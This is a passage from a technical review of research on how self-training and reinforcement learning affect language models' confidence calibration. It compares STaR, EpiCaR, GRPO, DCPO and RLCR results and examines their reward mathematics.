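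Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue in *EpiCaR* that this kind of training harms calibration. In their account, a model that sees only correct solutions learns what they look like but not how they differ from incorrect ones, so it becomes confident in flawed solutions. They borrow the term "calibration cost" from Hu and colleagues' work on post-training. The argument is plausible, but STaR's training data contains no judgments of solutions, so any change in how the model judges them is a side effect that could improve or worsen calibration.

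In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train three Qwen2.5 models either to solve mathematics problems or to judge their own solutions. They then tested how often each model correctly judged another model's solutions.

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
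| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems left one model's judgment unchanged, made another's worse and improved the third's almost as much as training to judge did. Training to judge improved all three models' judgment. It also produced about the same accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks as training to solve, with much shorter reasoning. GRPO makes wrong solutions less likely, whereas STaR discards them, so the comparison between the two methods isn't exact.

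A solution with faulty reasoning can also match the answer key. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, gives the example of a solution that contains the step 9 × 5 = 50 but still ends with the correct answer, 45. When Zhang checked the arithmetic and consistency of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's solutions to grade-school problems, about 34% of those with correct answers failed. Some of these failures may be the checker's mistakes, since it relies on simple text patterns.

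Over five rounds, training on every solution with a correct answer raised accuracy from 80.5% to a peak of 86.6%, before it ended at 85.8%. Keeping only those whose reasoning also passed a check raised accuracy to 91.0%. Training on one randomly chosen solution per problem, right or wrong, lowered it to 73.2%, though that run also had less than a sixth as much data in the first round. Zhang did not measure confidence, but the result matters for any method that teaches a model to call its correct answers correct, because some of those answers come from bad reasoning.

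### Training on "yes" and "no"

*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used both correct and incorrect solutions to train a separate verifier, which picks the best of several candidate answers. EpiCaR instead teaches the same model to solve problems and to judge its solutions.

In each round of EpiCaR, the model samples several solutions to every training problem. The correct solutions are added to the training set, as in STaR. Every solution, right or wrong, is also added a second time, followed by a question about whether its answer is correct and the label "yes" or "no". If two of eight samples are correct, STaR trains on those two solutions, while EpiCaR trains on the same two plus eight judgments, two labeled "yes" and six labeled "no". The training loss is cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule, so the model minimizes its expected loss on the judgments by giving "yes" the true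 probability that the solution is correct.

The test measures that same probability. Yeom and colleagues call it verbalized confidence, but the model doesn't write a number. They ask it whether its answer is correct and compute

$$c = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})},$$

which makes it a relative of P(True).

The EpiCaR experiments trained three Llama-3 and three Qwen-3 models for three rounds on MATH, a set of competition problems. For both EpiCaR and STaR, each round continued from the previous round's model, whereas the original STaR restarted from the base model. The experiments also forced every solution to end with an answer in the expected format, because otherwise a correct solution with a missing bracket would be labeled "no". Without this step, Llama-3-8B's accuracy after training was 2.6% instead of 14.5%, and its AUROC was 0.507 instead of 0.594.

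The paper lists 12,500 problems in the training split, but that is the size of the whole MATH dataset, including the test problems. This is probably a reporting error, since the gains in accuracy are too small to suggest that the model memorized the test problems.

### Does STaR harm calibration?

The figures in each cell are for the base model, STaR and EpiCaR, in that order.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
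|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3 / 3.5 / 3.3 | 0.525 / 0.491 / 0.573 | 0.841 / 0.838 / 0.871 | 0.740 / 0.737 / 0.800 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6 / 7.4 / 8.6 | 0.555 / 0.562 / 0.568 | 0.376 / 0.382 / 0.108 | 0.216 / 0.219 / 0.097 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3 / 13.5 / 14.4 | 0.544 / 0.570 / 0.595 | 0.496 / 0.494 / 0.415 | 0.368 / 0.365 / 0.298 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4 / 38.2 / 42.3 | 0.408 / 0.430 / 0.637 | 0.101 / 0.124 / 0.297 | 0.255 / 0.257 / 0.323 |
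| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7 / 43.2 / 43.5 | 0.676 / 0.765 / 0.835 | 0.093 / 0.273 / 0.137 | 0.232 / 0.283 / 0.193 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9 / 49.5 / 49.8 | 0.727 / 0.710 / 0.797 | 0.196 / 0.179 / 0.131 | 0.259 / 0.258 / 0.206 |

Yeom and colleagues write that STaR "consistently incurs a calibration cost", but their table doesn't support this. STaR raised ECE in three models and lowered it in three, and five of the six changes were 0.023 or less. The sixth was in Qwen-3-4B, whose ECE nearly tripled from 0.093 to 0.273. AUROC rose in four models, including Qwen-3-4B, so that model's confidence became better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones even as its level matched accuracy less closely.

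Whether STaR appears to harm or help calibration depends on the prompt. The researchers also tested every model with a prompt containing examples of "slow thinking", reasoning that includes self-checks and backtracking. With that prompt, Qwen-3-4B's ECE fell from 0.275 before STaR to 0.150 after it, while accuracy rose from 28% to 56%.

Llama changed very little under STaR on every measure, including accuracy. The models had so few correct solutions to learn from that three rounds of training may have had little effect on them. If so, the results are weak evidence of how a more effective run would affect confidence. The paper's tables also cover only the starting and final models, so we can't tell from them whether calibration worsened steadily or changed in a single round.

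### What EpiCaR improved

The evidence that EpiCaR improves discrimination is stronger. Its AUROC is higher than both the base model's and STaR's at all six model sizes. Qwen-3-1.7B is the clearest example. Before training, it was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones (AUROC 0.408), and EpiCaR reversed this.

Calibration results are more mixed. EpiCaR raised ECE in three of the six models, by 0.196 for Qwen-3-1.7B, 0.044 for Qwen-3-4B and 0.030 for Llama-3-1B. Qwen-3-4B's Brier score still improved, because better discrimination outweighed the rise in calibration error. Qwen-3-1.7B's Brier score worsened to 0.323, whereas always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence would have scored 0.244. Rescaling its confidence with a single temperature cut its ECE from 0.297 to 0.079, so most of the error was in the overall level of its confidence.

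Llama-3-1B's result is harder to explain. Its average confidence rose from about 87% to 90% on problems it solved 3% of the time. Yeom and colleagues suggest that it produced too few correct solutions to learn to tell them from incorrect ones. That could explain poor discrimination, but training on judgments that are nearly all "no" should at least have made the model less confident.

Llama-3-3B had the largest fall in ECE, from 0.376 to 0.108, but its AUROC rose only from 0.555 to 0.568. It seems to have learned mainly to state low confidence, since its answers are usually wrong. Giving every answer a confidence of 8.6% would have produced a Brier score of 0.078, better than the 0.097 it got with EpiCaR. Of the models trained with EpiCaR, only the two larger Qwen models had better Brier scores than their constant-confidence baselines.

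A shift in overall confidence learned on one set of problems can be wrong for another. On GSM8K, which the models had not trained on, Qwen-3-1.7B solved 79% of the problems after EpiCaR, but its ECE was 0.671, up from 0.445. At least 0.46 of that 0.671 must come from underconfidence, because confidence in any bin can exceed accuracy by at most the bin's error rate, so overconfidence can add no more than the overall error rate, 0.207, to ECE. The model had trained on problems where most of its answers were wrong, and its confidence probably stayed low on easier ones. Qwen-3-8B's ECE on GSM8K also rose, from 0.215 to 0.364, although its AUROC improved.

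Better discrimination should help when a model samples many answers and weights each vote by its confidence. Yeom and colleagues report that EpiCaR with 10 weighted votes matches STaR with 30 unweighted ones. On MATH-500, Qwen-3-8B scored 58.0% with EpiCaR and 57.8% with STaR, a difference of one question. But EpiCaR scored 57.4% with 10 unweighted votes, so the confidence weights account for only three of the 500 questions. Without either training method, the model also scored 58.0% with 30 unweighted votes, which makes STaR a weak baseline here.

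### Rounds that revise answers without training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, report that repeated "self-improvement" makes models overconfident, but they use the term for something different. Their model answers a question, writes feedback on its answer, and then revises the answer in light of the feedback:

$$f^{(t)} = \mathrm{LLM}(q, a^{(t)}), \qquad a^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{LLM}(q, a^{(t)}, f^{(t)}).$$

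Here $q$ is the question, $a^{(t)}$ the answer in round $t$ and $f^{(t)}$ the feedback. Only the prompt changes from round to round. The weights stay fixed and there is no answer key, so the results can't show how repeated training affects calibration. One variant fine-tuned the model once, before the rounds began.

They tested Llama-2-7B-chat and a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU, taking confidence from token probabilities. ECE generally rose over the rounds, and high-confidence answers were less accurate in the fifth round than in the first. Part of the rise for Llama-2 may come only from its accuracy, which fell over the rounds with the basic prompt. The fine-tuning improved both accuracy and ECE for Llama-2 and worsened both for the other model.

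### When to calibrate

Huang and colleagues also compared applying a temperature correction once before the rounds, once after them, and after every round. In their abstract, they describe calibration at every round as the most effective, but in their results section and conclusion they favour a single correction at the end, which gave a markedly lower ECE than the other two schedules. For Llama-2, those two schedules ended with a higher ECE than revision with no calibration.

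An early correction plausibly goes out of date because each revision can change both the answer and the confidence. The poor result for calibrating every round is puzzling, since that schedule also ends with a calibration under the paper's formula. Huang and colleagues suggest that the alternation dilutes the effect, but they don't test this.

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) offers better evidence on timing during training, because its five rounds change the model's weights. In every round, Qwen3-1.7B answered the same 3,000 trivia questions and trained on all its answers, without checking them against a key. On 600 multiple-choice questions, accuracy went from 57.3% to 56.7% and AUROC from 0.711 to 0.704, both negligible changes.

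The starting model's average confidence was already 96%, so raw ECE had little room to rise. Sumit and colleagues therefore fitted a temperature to calibrate the starting model and kept it for later rounds. By the fifth round, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. The original temperature gave an ECE of 0.090 and a new one fitted to labels gave 0.089, so calibrating before training worked about as well as calibrating after it.

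Updating the temperature mattered much more when training changed the model's confidence more. In another version of the loop, the researchers replaced half of the model's answers with reference answers from the dataset. The old temperature then left the model underconfident by 19 points, with an ECE of 0.192. A new temperature cut the ECE to 0.074. The researchers chose it without labels, by matching the model's average entropy on the test questions to that of the calibrated starting model.

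However, in the ordinary loop, accuracy on the fifth of questions where the model was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, and a temperature can't repair that.

Sumit and colleagues trace the rise in confidence to details of the training. If a model trains on all its samples, $z(y)$ in the earlier formula is always 1, so the sum on the right is fixed at 1 and its gradient is zero. On average, such training does not make the model more confident. Their loop differed from this case by training on each answer twice and never sampling the least likely tokens. In a single run with neither difference, the entropy of the model's answers stayed flat.

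STaR's filter removes that neutrality because it makes correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely. Sumit and colleagues did not test a filter that keeps only correct answers. Adding one to their loop and testing each round with both the old temperature and a new one would show whether the filter changes calibration and whether a temperature can correct any change.

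## Confidence when reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers

Like STaR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not take a model's confidence into account. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma and colleagues argue that this inevitably makes models overconfident. Their main evidence is a run training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the DeepScaleR mathematics problems, with the model's long "thinking" mode off. They report testing it during training on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, with eight samples per problem. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

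### Which confidence rose?

The PCE figures come from the model's token probabilities, not from its stated confidence. They match, to three decimal places, the paper's average token-probability PCE over five mathematics benchmarks. For AIME24 alone, the results table lists 0.431 before training and 0.505 after, so the paper seems to have mislabelled either the test or the numbers. The PCE of stated confidence fell instead, from 0.426 to 0.363.

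The average confidence of 0.98 is hard to reconcile with the paper's other numbers. ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The trained model got 42.5% on AIME24, so an average confidence of 0.98 would mean an ECE of at least 0.555, but the table lists 0.370 for token probabilities. The paper also defines this confidence as the product of all the token probabilities. Responses averaged about 1,300 tokens after training, so a product of 0.98 would require a probability of about 99.998% on every token. Perhaps the plot uses a different formula, such as a per-token average.

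The table also pairs a PCE of 0.505 with that ECE of 0.370, but PCE can't be larger than ECE because it leaves out some of ECE's terms. Dividing by the number of overconfident answers instead of all answers would produce such values. Average token-probability ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 during training.

Thirty problems are enough to detect a rise of 0.10 in average confidence, because the standard error of the starting average would be only about 0.014 even if all eight samples for a problem had the same confidence. They are too few to detect a change of 0.05 in PCE, which also depends on accuracy. The standard error of accuracy on AIME24 is between 3 and 9 percentage points, depending on how often the samples for a problem succeed or fail together. Averaging over five benchmarks reduces the error less than the total number of problems would suggest, because four of the benchmarks have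 45 problems or fewer and each counts as much as the fifth, which has 500.

### Stated confidence in three versions of the experiment

Two groups have since trained the same model with GRPO on problems from the same source, and asked it for its confidence before and after training. Their results are in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Each cell in the table gives the figure before training, then the figure after.

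| Study | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| Ni and colleagues | 47.3% → 60.2% | 0.508 → 0.339 | 0.631 → 0.723 |
| Fan and colleagues | 43.9% → 70.6% | 0.472 → 0.199 | 0.644 → 0.775 |

ECE fell in all three, mostly because accuracy rose. Ni and colleagues also report that average stated confidence was 0.983 before training and 0.974 after. It started so close to 1 that RLVR could hardly have raised it.

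The studies disagree about discrimination. AUROC fell almost to chance in Ma and colleagues' run but rose in the other two studies. I give more weight to the rise because two groups found it and one of them averaged three training runs, though AUROC varied a lot across those runs. Fan and colleagues also had the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a confidence number, which may have helped raise AUROC.

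A test on factual questions avoids the accuracy problem, because Ni and colleagues' model answered almost the same share correctly after the mathematics training (31.1%) as before (31.2%). Its average stated confidence fell only from 0.931 to 0.908, so it was badly overconfident both before and after RLVR. Its ECE fell from 0.638 to 0.612, and its AUROC rose from 0.580 to 0.612.

This is roughly what the reward should produce. Suppose the model writes a confidence figure $c$ after its answer $y$. The answer's advantage $A(y)$ is the same whatever figure follows, so the average push on the choice of figure is

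$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[A(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(c \mid y)\big] = A(y)\,\nabla \sum_c \pi(c \mid y) = 0,$$

where $\pi(c \mid y)$ is the probability of writing $c$ after $y$. These probabilities always sum to 1, so the sum has no gradient. Stated confidence can still drift, because the same weights produce the answer and the figure, but the reward doesn't aim it anywhere.

The trained model's probabilities and activations also contain more information about its errors than its stated confidence does. Fan and colleagues replaced the sampled confidence score with the average implied by the model's probabilities for each digit. For a model trained with GRPO, this raised AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 without further training, but barely changed ECE. Ni and colleagues trained a small network on the finished model's internal activations and got an AUROC of 0.872. An earlier, similar classifier from Ma and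 colleagues got 0.575, but it used only token probabilities, so the result is weak evidence for their conclusion that RLVR distorts the model's internal representations.

### Does the reward force certainty?

Ma and colleagues' theory starts from the quantity that RLVR maximizes. For a single question, this is the total probability of all correct solutions:

$$J = \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{correct}} \pi(y).$$

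They state that, without an added reward for variety, any optimum puts all the probability on one correct solution. This is too strong, because the objective allows that collapse but doesn't require it. If a question has two correct solutions, a model that splits its probability evenly between them scores 1, and so does a model that always gives the same one. The proof in their appendix shows that every distribution over correct solutions is optimal, and it arrives at a single solution only by considering just the corners of the set of optima.

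Training may still concentrate a model's probability on a single solution. Under the update rule that He and colleagues used to analyse majority votes, every correct solution's probability grows by the same factor, so two correct solutions that start at 40% and 20% end at 67% and 33%. With only eight samples per question, though, the rarer solution will sometimes not be sampled and will lose probability by chance. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) claims only that maximizing average reward "can" concentrate a model on single outputs. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) observed confidence moving toward 1 for both right and wrong responses during GRPO training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

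A model that collapses onto a correct solution is right to be certain of it, so this isn't overconfidence either. Ma and colleagues' argument also requires that certainty learned on the training questions carry over to similar questions, where the favoured solution may be wrong. That seems plausible to me, but they don't test it directly.

### The claimed conflict between accuracy and calibration

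Their other result says that, for an overconfident model, improving accuracy and improving calibration pull the weights in opposing directions. Let $R(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ is correct and 0 if not, and let $\varphi(y)$ be the confidence attached to it. Accuracy $a$ is the average of $R$, and average confidence $c$ is the average of $\varphi$. The argument goes like this:

1. To raise accuracy, training shifts probability toward correct responses. To raise average confidence, it would shift probability toward confident ones.
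2. The inner product of two gradients is positive if a step along one also makes progress along the other. Using the Fisher metric, which measures a step by how much it changes the model's outputs, the inner product here is a covariance:

$$\langle \nabla a, \nabla c \rangle = \mathrm{Cov}(R, \varphi).$$

3. The paper assumes that this covariance is positive, meaning that correct responses tend to be more confident.
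4. It also assumes that the model is overconfident, so $c > a$. The calibration loss $\ell$ then grows with $c$, and reducing it means lowering $c$. This reverses the sign:

$$\langle \nabla a, -\nabla \ell \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, \varphi) < 0.$$

(The covariance formula is exact only if the model can adjust every response's probability independently, which a real network can't do.)

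The last step of the argument fails because it treats accuracy as fixed, even though training is raising it. Suppose a model gives a right answer with confidence 0.9 half the time and a wrong answer with confidence 0.7 the other half. Its accuracy is 0.50 and its average confidence is 0.80, a gap of 0.30. If training makes the right answer 60% likely and the confidence in each answer stays the same, accuracy rises to 0.60 and average confidence to 0.82. Confidence has risen, as the argument implies, but the gap has shrunk to 0.22.

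This isn't a quirk of the example. Take the squared gap $(c-a)^2$ as the loss and let both quantities move:

$$\langle \nabla a, -\nabla (c-a)^2 \rangle = 2(c-a)\big[\mathrm{Var}(R) - \mathrm{Cov}(R,\varphi)\big].$$

The covariance equals $\mathrm{Var}(R)$ times the difference between average confidence on right and on wrong responses. That difference can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 only if confidence is 1 on every right response and 0 on every wrong one, in which case the model isn't overconfident. The right-hand side is therefore positive for any overconfident model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Under the paper's own assumptions, a small step toward higher accuracy narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy.

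A narrower version of the claim holds. If a calibration reward holds accuracy fixed and penalizes confident responses as a whole, it will discourage some correct ones. This is a reasonable concern about rewards that combine accuracy and calibration, such as RLCR, one of the baselines in the paper. But it doesn't mean every combined reward must fail. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives conditions under which a single reward scheme encourages both.

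### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues' remedy is Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO). The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reasoning and answer earn the usual reward for correctness. The confidence $c$ earns

$$-\,|c - t|, \qquad t = \lambda m + (1-\lambda)R,$$

where $m$ is the share of correct answers in the group of eight, $R$ is 1 if this answer is correct and 0 if not, and $\lambda$ is 0.5 in the main version. DCPO turns each reward into its own advantage and uses a mask so that each advantage affects only its own tokens. The two parts still share all the model's weights.

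If six of eight answers are correct, the confidence target is 0.875 for a correct answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. Including the group's accuracy makes the target less noisy than using only 1 or 0. The drawback is that a model able to spot all its own mistakes should report 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, but this reward favors less extreme values. Fan and colleagues prove that, with squared error, a blended target moves the optimal stated confidence toward the model's average success rate on the question.

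Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to calibrated confidence under a strictly proper scoring rule, but the reward uses the absolute difference between stated confidence and its target, which isn't one. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time and can't tell which attempts are right. If its targets are 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, always reporting 0.8 gives an average penalty of 0.20, while reporting its actual accuracy, 0.6, gives 0.24.

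DCPO still worked well in tests. Averaged over the five benchmarks, stated-confidence ECE fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128 after DCPO. Accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as the 60.4% that GRPO reached when the model wasn't asked for its confidence. When the rewards were not separated, accuracy dropped to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. Using only group accuracy as the target gave an ECE of 0.209, worse than the blend, even though this is the version in which an honest report earns the most reward in the example above.

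The repeats are less flattering. Both columns for GRPO use the prompt that asks for confidence.

| Study | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, DCPO | ECE, GRPO | ECE, DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 57.4% | 60.8% | 0.372 | 0.128 |
| Ni and colleagues | 60.2% | 58.8% | 0.339 | 0.139 |
| Fan and colleagues | 70.6% | 72.2% | 0.199 | 0.217 |

Ni and colleagues confirm that DCPO greatly reduces ECE, but not that it does so without losing accuracy. They report a loss of 5.0 percentage points because they compare DCPO with the 63.8% that GRPO scored when the model wasn't asked for its confidence. Most of that loss comes from the request itself. In Fan and colleagues' runs, DCPO maintained accuracy but didn't improve ECE on mathematics, although AUROC rose from 0.775 to 0.848. When they trained on code and tested on mathematics, DCPO did improve ECE, which was 0.205 compared with 0.335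 for GRPO.

### Overconfidence from GRPO's normalization

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025), which Ma and colleagues cite as evidence that RLVR damages calibration, shows GRPO causing overconfidence under a reward other than correctness alone. The model predicted the probability of a noisy yes-or-no outcome, such as whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the actual outcome, which is a proper scoring rule and should lead to honest predictions.

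With GRPO it didn't. Qwen3-4B ended with an ECE of 0.292 on the gene experiments, compared with 0.040 or less under PPO, under a related method called RLOO, and under GRPO without its division by the group's standard deviation. Accuracy was 67% or 68% in every case, so it can't explain the difference. (For GRPO, Bereket and Leskovec deliberately tested a late checkpoint, after its validation score had started to fall, to see where training was heading.)

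Dividing by the standard deviation distorts the rewards because their spread depends on the outcome. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and a group contains the predictions 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.12 if the outcome is yes and 0.28 if it is no. Dividing by these numbers enlarges both the bonus for high confidence when the outcome is yes and the penalty for it when the outcome is no, but it enlarges the bonus more than twice as much.

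| Prediction | Average advantage, no division | Average advantage, with division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| 0.8 | −0.01 | +0.45 |

Without the division, training favours the true value. With it, training strongly favours 0.8, and as the predictions move up the bias gets worse.

When the reward is for correct answers, the division scales every advantage for a question by the same factor. This changes how much each question counts but not which of its answers training makes more likely, so the result does not carry over directly. It matters more for training that uses GRPO to reward confidence itself.

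### Why reasoning models can state their confidence better

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the idea that RLVR causes overconfidence. It compares six reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families on six datasets. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model's stated confidence was better calibrated on every measure. On trivia, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, although their accuracy was nearly equal (72.7% and 71.8%).

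The count of 33 is slightly uncertain because the main tables give identical results for QwQ and for Qwen3 in thinking mode on all six datasets, which looks like a copying error. The results also depend on how the models express confidence. They chose among ten labelled ranges, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain number instead, the reasoning models kept their lead in AUROC but lost much of their lead in ECE. On one set of factual questions, GLM-Z1's ECE was clearly worse than its chat counterpart's (0.306 against 0.217).

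Still, their experiments are good evidence that the benefit comes from what a model writes before it states its confidence. When they cut the detours and second thoughts from R1-Distill's reasoning, its ECE on trivia rose from 0.042 to 0.161 and its accuracy stayed the same. When they showed an ordinary GLM-4 model three examples of such reasoning, without any training, its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796.

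The two sets of results mostly concern different questions. Ma and colleagues trained one model with its thinking mode off and found that its token probabilities became sharper. Yoon and colleagues compared the stated confidence of models that reason at length with that of models that don't. RLVR could sharpen a model's probabilities, leave its stated confidence near the maximum when it answers briefly, and also teach it to reason in a way that reveals some of its uncertainty.

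Yoon and colleagues' data provide little evidence about the effect of RLVR alone. R1-Distill was trained on another model's written reasoning, not with reinforcement learning. The closest before-and-after comparison is between R1-Distill and OR1-Preview, which had further reinforcement learning. On trivia, ECE went from 0.042 to 0.052 and AUROC from 0.782 to 0.795, changes small enough to be noise. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), by contrast, found that models trained with reinforcement learning, such as DeepSeek-R1, were better calibrated than their chat counterparts. It also found that fine-tuning on written reasoning often worsened stated confidence on factual questions, which seems inconsistent with R1-Distill's good results on trivia.

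A reasoning model can be better calibrated than a chat model and still be poorly calibrated. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested Qwen3-14B as a reasoning model on factual questions. Before applying its own correction, the paper found an ECE of 0.178 on the kinds of question used for that correction and 0.542 on others.

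## Reinforcement learning that also rewards accurate confidence

The reward in RLVR ignores stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this by subtracting a penalty for inaccurate confidence. They call the method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). If $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

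$$R = z - (c - z)^2.$$

The penalty is the Brier score of a single answer. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 50%, they earn 0.75 and −0.25.

### Why stating the true probability earns the most

Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right. Its expected Brier score is $p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$, so the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

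The average reward is largest when $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$. If the model has an even chance of being right, stating 0.5 earns 0.25 on average and stating 0.9 earns 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Not every calibration penalty has this property. A model can always get a reward of exactly 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under RLCR, this never beats an honest attempt with accurate confidence, since $p^2$ is never negative. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest attempt would have an expected reward of $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is −0.19 at $p = 0.5$ and negative for any $p$ between 0 and about 0.65. In that range, the model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove that the approach works for proper scoring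 rules with a limit on the penalty, if the reward for correctness is large enough. The weighting matters even for the Brier score. If the penalty counted double, an honest attempt would have an expected reward of $2p^2 - p$, which is negative for any $p$ between 0 and 0.5.

### Results in and out of domain

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. To vary how much information the model had, they removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, then its confidence as a number. The researchers compared RLCR with RLVR, and with RLVR plus a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were correct. The right-hand columns show average results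 on six other datasets, which cover trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR and a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
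| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The RLVR row matches the scores of a model that claims 100% confidence in every answer. ECE and the Brier score both equal the error rate, and AUROC is at chance. Average confidence was about 93% before training, so RLVR raised it here, unlike in the Qwen3-8B runs described earlier, where confidence started near the maximum. The harm to calibration is easiest to see on the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed but ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

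RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lost about one point of accuracy compared with RLVR. Its confidence there was only modestly better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones than a constant would be, since always stating the overall accuracy would have given a Brier score of 0.235, not far above RLCR's 0.21. The separate classifier was almost as good on HotpotQA but worse on the other datasets, and it requires running a second large model.

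An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. Damani and colleagues suggest several reasons why RLCR nevertheless transferred better than the classifier. One is that the model's accuracy kept rising during training, so its confidence had to keep adapting, whereas the classifier learned from the answers of a model that had already finished training.

In a second experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems, ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with RLVR. A version first trained on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1 had the best calibration, but it lost a lot of accuracy on other subjects.

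Later runs with Qwen3-8B gave mixed results on whether RLCR lowers accuracy. A drop would be expected if rewards for accuracy and calibration conflict. Fan and colleagues got lower accuracy with RLCR than with plain GRPO, both on mathematics (68.2% against 70.6%) and on code (55.3% against 58.1%). Wang and colleagues, who studied confidence before and during this kind of training, got higher accuracy with RLCR than with RLVR (65.3% against 64.2%) on a different mix of mathematics tests.

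### What a falling ECE curve can hide

Wang and colleagues first sampled ten answers per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and stated confidence clustered at a few high values even when the answer was wrong. They call this starting distribution the *confidence prior*.

They then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and two related methods, DCPO and CoCA. During training, ECE fell from 0.24–0.26 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell with all three methods, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68.

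ECE can fall this way if the model just lowers its average confidence, but a developer who plotted only ECE would probably conclude that the model was learning to recognize its mistakes. If a model that is right 60% of the time switches from stating 90% on every answer to stating 60% on every answer, its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0. RLCR's average reward, which is accuracy minus the Brier score, would also improve, from 0.27 to 0.36. Of the three measures, only AUROC would show that the model had not become any better at judging individual answers, because it would stay at 0.5.

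Something close to this happened on DROP, a reading comprehension test. The DCPO model had an ECE of only 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.59. Its Brier score was 0.133, only slightly better than the 0.138 it would have scored by always stating its overall accuracy.

The finished RLCR model had an average AUROC of 0.824 on eight mathematics benchmarks, up from 0.719 before training. This is hard to reconcile with the training curves, which show AUROC declining. One possible explanation is that the curves come from training batches, which excluded questions on which all eight answers were right or all were wrong. Those questions make right and wrong answers easiest to tell apart.

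Even so, the model's confidence varied too little with difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. Since the ECE on each test limits the gap between average confidence and accuracy, average confidence must have been about 84% on MATH-500, where the model got 91% right, and about 74% on MinervaMath, where it got 52% right. The model was underconfident on the easier test and badly overconfident on the harder one. Pooling the two tests would partly cancel these errors and make ECE look better than it was on MinervaMath.

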